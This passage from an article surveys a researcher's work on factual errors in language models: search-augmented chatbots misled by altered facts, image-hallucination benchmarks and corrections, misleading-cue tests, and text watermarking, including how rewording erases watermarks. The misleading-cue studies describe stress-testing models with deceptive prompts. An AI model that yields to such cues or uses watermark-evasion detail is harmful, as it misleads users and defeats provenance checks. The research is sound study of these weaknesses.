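The overall gap depends heavily on which products and settings are included. For Bing, the 31.6% figure counts only "Balanced" mode, which had an error rate of 23.3%. In "Precise" mode, which searched for more keywords, Bing got 18.5% wrong, practically the same as GPT-4, the model it was built on (18.8%). YouChat accounts for much of the rest of the gap. It got 51.5% wrong when the test sentences were statements but only 27.7% when they were questions, slightly less than GPT-3.5-Turbo (30.1%), which the team took to be its underlying model. Poor use of search therefore explains the gap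 better than search itself does.

In a sample of 200 wrong answers, 32% contradicted themselves, typically by agreeing with a false claim and then giving the correct fact. Bing and Perplexity also did badly on sentences with altered numbers, but they made no mistakes when the team left the number blank for them to fill in. They could find the right information but failed to compare it with what the user had written.

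The study is small, with error rates based on variations of 43 original facts. Hu and colleagues note that they tested only factual queries and did not test search systems built on open models. The commercial products differed from the plain models in ways other than search, such as their hidden instructions, so even the comparison between Bing and GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

In his talk on 29 March 2024, Hu presented Pinocchio and the search study as one line of research. He said that models had serious deficiencies in using factual knowledge, "especially in resisting adversarial examples", and that this had led to the work on search engines. He warned that slightly altered facts could lead a model to make wrong medical decisions. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo did best on Pinocchio's adversarial task, partly because that task has only two possible answers. Hu's comment makes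 more sense if it refers to the drop within the task, where the model's F1 score fell from 84 on automatically generated questions to 64 on questions people had written to deceive.

Hu also told the audience that search engines of this kind were more prone to factual errors than models without retrieval. That claim is too broad for a study that used only misleading sentences. He hadn't abandoned retrieval, which his homepage at the time listed among his group's methods for reducing hallucination. Search now works very well on straightforward questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark meant to test what models remember, reports nearly perfect scores when models may use tools, which makes it useless as a memory test in that setting. Its questions aren't designed to mislead, so the result doesn't show that the weakness from 2024 has gone.

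### Tables, conversations and prevention

Hu's later work on factual accuracy, led by others, covers situations that Pinocchio treated briefly or left out. *StructFact* (2025), led by Sirui Huang with Hu as a middle author, expands on Pinocchio's structural task. Its 8,340 questions test whether models can work out facts from structured data such as tables, and the models tested still had trouble with this.

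Pinocchio asks each question separately, but people often ask a chatbot several questions in a row. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), led by Junhao Chen with Hu as last author, tests long answers about medicine, finance and law at the end of a conversation. The model writes its own earlier replies, so any mistakes in them stay in the conversation and can affect the final answer. Over several turns, answers became less factually accurate and wordier. Retrieval reduced the decline in accuracy and in some cases reversed it, which is further evidence that the 2024 result was specific to particular products and misleading input.

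*A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025), by Shuliang Liu and colleagues with Hu again as last author, reviews ways to prevent false output. It groups the methods by whether they improve the data a model learns from or consults, its reasoning, or its resistance to manipulative input. The survey reports that such defences improve on conventional methods by "up to 63%". That figure is the best case, so the typical gain could be much smaller, and it comes from comparing results in existing studies rather than from a new experiment that ran all the methods on the same test.

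## The research group at HKUST (Guangzhou)

At HKUST(GZ), Hu went from leading most of his papers to supervising papers led by others. One of his doctoral students, Yibo Yan, co-authored eight of the 24 conference papers that Hu's dblp entry listed for 2025 by mid-September. Shuliang Liu, Xin Zou and Junzhuo Li are also regular co-authors. All three have led papers with Hu as last author, so he probably supervises them too.

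On his homepage in March 2024, Hu asked applicants for good coding skills and a basic understanding of natural language processing. They did not need to have a computer science degree or share his research interests. He often preferred a student with a single first-author paper to one who had joined many projects without leading any. Research assistants, visiting students and interns could work remotely.

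The group also has outside funding. *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (Dang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the group, acknowledges a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, several from Guangdong and Guangzhou, and a research fund connected with the financial technology company Ant Group.

Hu's homepage lists four research directions: hallucination, trustworthiness, multimodal models and science. The first three overlap heavily. Hu calls reducing hallucination "a prerequisite" for using language models in areas like healthcare or finance, though he doesn't say how low the error rate would have to be. He also lists watermarks among his methods for reducing hallucination, which is a stretch because a watermark can help show where a text came from but doesn't make it more accurate.

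### From first author to last author

The change in Hu's role shows up clearly in the journal and conference papers in Hu's dblp entry:

| Year | First author | Last author | Other positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 2023 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 2025, to 18 September | 2 | 14 | 10 | 26 |

The shift came about a year after his appointment, probably because papers take months to write and publish, and much of what appeared in 2024 came from his doctoral work. The two papers he led in 2025 are also a poor guide to his group's work. Both are about finding related data tables, and several of his coauthors on them had worked with him on the subject in 2023.

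### Errors about what an image shows

A multimodal language model turns an image into vectors, called visual tokens, and processes them together with the words of the question. It may then mention an object that isn't in the image, give a real object the wrong colour, or say that a boy is behind a sofa when he is in front of it. Most earlier benchmarks dealt with single objects. *Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models correctly identify the relations between objects. Hu was the last author of the paper, which appeared in the Findings volume of ACL 2025.

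Reefknot has more than 21,000 questions about 11,084 images from Visual Genome, a dataset of images labeled with objects and their relations. The team extracted triplets such as "boy, eating, food", which have the same form as the facts that Hu's early systems extracted from text. Some relations describe positions ("on", "behind") and others actions or states ("eating", "watching"). Four experts checked the questions over at least three rounds and removed those that a model could answer without the image, such as whether a window is on a wall.

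The table has the percentage of wrong answers for four of the twelve models:

| Model | Position, yes/no | Position, multiple choice | Position, open | Action, yes/no | Action, multiple choice | Action, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 40.9 | 42.7 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 48.8 |
| MiniCPM-7B | 31.9 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 27.7 | 16.7 | 46.0 |
| LLaVA-13B | 40.7 | 59.4 | 48.9 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 54.5 |
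| MiniGPT4-v2 | 46.7 | 78.0 | 61.3 | 43.7 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| Guessing | 50 | 75 | – | 50 | 75 | – |

MiniGPT4-v2 did slightly worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions about position. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models consistently make more errors about positions than about actions, perhaps because captions in the models' training data describe actions more often. This pattern holds for multiple-choice questions and nearly all the yes/no results, but not for open questions, where six of the twelve models did worse on actions.

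The team also noticed that models had low confidence in their wrong answers. On Reefknot, LLaVA gave its hallucinated answers an average probability of 67%. The team's remedy, Detect-then-Calibrate, therefore measures the entropy of the possible answers:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. With base-2 logarithms, a yes/no answer split 50–50 has an entropy of 1, while a 95–5 split has about 0.29. If the entropy exceeds 0.9, the method recalculates the answer using the probabilities from two layers before the end of the network. Otherwise it keeps the original answer, so it is less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

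| LLaVA-13B, wrong answers (%) | Reefknot | MMRel | R-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.06 | 40.43 | 29.52 |
| Best competing method | 35.73 | 39.22 | 22.05 |
| Detect-then-Calibrate | 34.50 | 21.73 | 22.02 |

The paper reports an average reduction of 9.75%, but the drops in its own table are 2.56, 18.70 and 7.50 percentage points, which average 9.6. The average is misleading because most of it comes from MMRel. The reduction is small on Reefknot itself, and a competing method did nearly as well on R-bench.

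It's also unclear why the method works. According to Zheng and colleagues, hallucinations arise in the last few layers, so slightly earlier layers can correct them. But their printed formula divides each answer's final probability by its earlier one, which penalizes answers the earlier layers favoured. If "yes" rose from 40% to 55% over the last two layers and "no" fell from 60% to 45%, "yes" would score higher. Either the experiments used a different formula or the explanation is incomplete.

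### Feeding the image back in

In *Look Twice Before You Answer*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that text gradually outweighs the image as a model processes a question. Their method, MemVR, reinserts the visual tokens partway through. Hu was also the last author of this paper, which appeared at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

MemVR uses the feed-forward network, a part of each layer that works somewhat like a lookup table. It compares the current vector $x$ with stored "keys" and adds up the matching "values", giving more weight to closer matches. MemVR does the same with the visual tokens $z_i$, using each one as both key and value, and mixes the result with the layer's normal output:

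$$\Delta = \sum_i \phi(\langle x, z_i\rangle)\,z_i \qquad\quad \text{output} = \alpha\Delta + (1-\alpha)\,\text{FFN}(x)$$

Here $\phi$ is the layer's usual activation function and $\alpha$ is the share of visual information. Shares between 5% and 35% helped, while larger ones made results worse. Nothing needs retraining, because the visual tokens already exist and have the right dimensions.

To determine when to do this, MemVR measures the uncertainty of each layer's next-word prediction as its entropy divided by the maximum possible entropy, so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all words are equally likely. For each token the model generates, MemVR adds the visual tokens at most once, to the layer after the first one whose uncertainty exceeds 0.75. In one example, GLM-4V-9B misread the price of tomatoes on a market sign as 9.00. With MemVR, it gave the correct price of 8.00.

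The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Test | Unmodified | With MemVR |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, MSCOCO images: is an object present? (% correct) | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| POPE, A-OKVQA images | 79.1 | 86.2 |
| POPE, GQA images | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| CHAIR: mentioned objects that aren't in the image (%) | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| HallusionBench (% correct) | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| MMBench, general ability (% correct) | 62.8 | 63.8 |

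The gains are large on POPE's simple yes/no questions and much smaller on HallusionBench. The paper's "15.6% improvement" on CHAIR is relative and corresponds to a drop of 2.4 percentage points. More unusually, MemVR didn't harm LLaVA's general ability. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), an older method that compares the model's predictions for the original image and a noisy copy, cut LLaVA's MMBench score from 62.8 to 54.2.

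MemVR increased the measured time per token by only about 4% and memory use by 1%, although the abstract reports no added time. VCD more than doubled the time. Zou and colleagues found that MemVR sometimes spoiled correct answers about celebrities, scenes and landmarks, probably because the original visual information was already sufficient. MemVR also can't supply knowledge that the model never had.

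*Vision-Language Introspection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, ACL 2026), on which Hu was again the last author, describes a more elaborate correction called VLI. It compares the model's predictions with and without the image. If they differ enough, VLI finds the part of the image that the suspect word depends on and makes two edited copies, one with only that part and one with only the background. It subtracts the model's internal state for the background copy from its state for the other copy, then adds half of the difference to every layer. If the two copies produce nearly the same prediction, that prediction probably comes from patterns learned in training, and VLI lowers the model's confidence in it.

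On LLaVA-1.5, VLI cut the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of open questions about images, from 58.3% to 45.6%. It also raised POPE accuracy on MSCOCO images from 83.8% to 89.6%. The abstract reports gains of this size on "advanced models", but LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. Without any correction, the newer Qwen3-VL had a hallucination rate of 40.6% on MMHal-Bench and an accuracy of 91.1% on POPE. This suggests that better base models can help more than corrections of this kind.

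VLI and MemVR are hard to compare on accuracy because the two papers report different starting scores for LLaVA-1.5. VLI almost certainly requires more computation, since it needs an image-editing model and several extra passes through the language model.

### Giving up a correct answer

A model can also interpret an image correctly and then change its answer because of something in the text. In an EMNLP 2025 paper with Hu as last author, Dang and colleagues asked models questions about images, then repeated the questions with a misleading cue. Explicit cues named a wrong option as the true answer. GPT-4o wrote the implicit cues, one of which accompanied a picture of a blue bus and noted that blue buses are rare in cities. The "misleading rate" is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

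The abstract puts the overall average above 86%, yet gives only about 67% for explicit cues and 81% for implicit ones. These numbers can't all describe the same set of questions, since an overall average can't be higher than both of its parts. The paper's tables explain the difference:

| Misleading rate (%) | Low difficulty | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues, 17 models | 45.9 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.2 |
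| Implicit cues, 17 models | 73.6 | 80.8 | 87.7 | 80.7 |
| Explicit cues, 12 open models after training | 4.8 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Implicit cues, 12 open models after training | 22.6 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 32.8 |

The 86% figure applies only to the hardest questions. The benchmark's averages also overstate the problem, because the team built it from questions on which explicit cues had already misled at least six of the twelve open models. Those models averaged 65% on nine standard datasets, which is a better estimate for ordinary questions but still very high. Explicit cues made GPT-4o, which was not used to select the questions, switch away from 27% of its correct answers at the lowest difficulty and 78% at the highest.

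Warning the models about misleading content left the rate at around 70%. Training on 2,000 examples worked far better, as the table shows, but it may have made the models too resistant to hints. On SEED-Bench, another set of image questions, correct hints fixed only 15.6% of the trained models' wrong answers. Before training, correct hints had fixed about 83% of wrong answers across the nine standard datasets. The trained models seem to ignore hints in general rather than check them against the image, as they ideally would.

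### Marking generated text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern placed in generated text so that a detector can recognize it. In the basic method, a secret key and the preceding words determine a "favoured" list of tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. The generator makes tokens on the list slightly more likely. A reader is unlikely to notice, but a detector with the key can count them and calculate

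$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $G$ is the number that came from the favoured lists, and $\gamma$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 130 of them favoured, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so $z$ is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 90,000 cases. With the same 65% share in a text of 40 tokens, $z$ would be 1.9, which is too low to justify accusing anyone of using a language model.

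This method has two weaknesses. Rewording a text can erase the pattern, because it changes the preceding words and therefore the lists. Anyone who runs the detector needs the key, which would also let them forge the watermark. Aiwei Liu, a frequent co-author of Hu's from Tsinghua, led a paper on each problem. Both papers appeared at ICLR 2024, with Hu as third author.

*A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) presents a watermark designed to survive rewording. A small language model such as BERT turns the preceding text into a vector that represents its meaning, and a second network computes from that vector how much to favour each token. A paraphrase has a similar vector, so the pattern of favoured tokens changes little.

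*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses one neural network to create the watermark and another to detect it, so a company could publish the detector and keep the generator secret. Detection was about as accurate as calculating $z$ with the key. Working out the watermark from the detector proved difficult, but "unforgeable" is a strong word for a result that rests on experiments. The watermark survived one round of rewriting, but the team did not test more.

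Hu is also the ninth of eleven authors on MarkLLM (2024), an open-source toolkit for watermarking language models. Leyi Pan led the project.

*PMark* (2025), led by Jiahao Huo with Hu as seventh of eight authors, appeared at ICLR 2026. It watermarks whole sentences by scoring possible sentences on several secret tests, or "channels", and choosing the one that best fits a secret pattern. It is designed to leave the model's writing nearly unchanged. With one channel, the distortion is at most the difference between the chance of a positive score and one half. For example, if the model's next sentence has a 55% chance of scoring positive, the watermark shifts at most 5% of the total probability from some sentences to others. For several channels, the evidence comes partly from measurements, in which watermarked text was about as predictable to a language model as unmarked text.

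Other groups are working on watermarks based on meaning. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) combined the meaning of the context with that of individual tokens. Their watermark survived translation particularly well, and text quality remained competitive at lower watermark strengths.

A 2025 study led by Pan and co-authored by Hu found that watermarks do not reliably protect models from unauthorized distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

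### Other work

The group's other papers cover interpretability, safety, efficiency and education. Junzhuo Li and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token. Disabling the ten most important components cut performance on geography questions by 43% in a deep model and 76% in a shallower one. SafeEraser, led by Junkai Chen, uses unlearning, which removes selected information from a trained model, to make multimodal models safer. Yubo Gao and colleagues trained models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the problem. This improved accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and used fewer tokens than standard step-by-step reasoning. Yan led much of the work on education, including ErrorRadar, which tests whether models can find and classify students' mistakes in 2,500 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o, the best model tested, was still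 around 10% behind human experts, according to the ACL Anthology's *Yibo Yan*.
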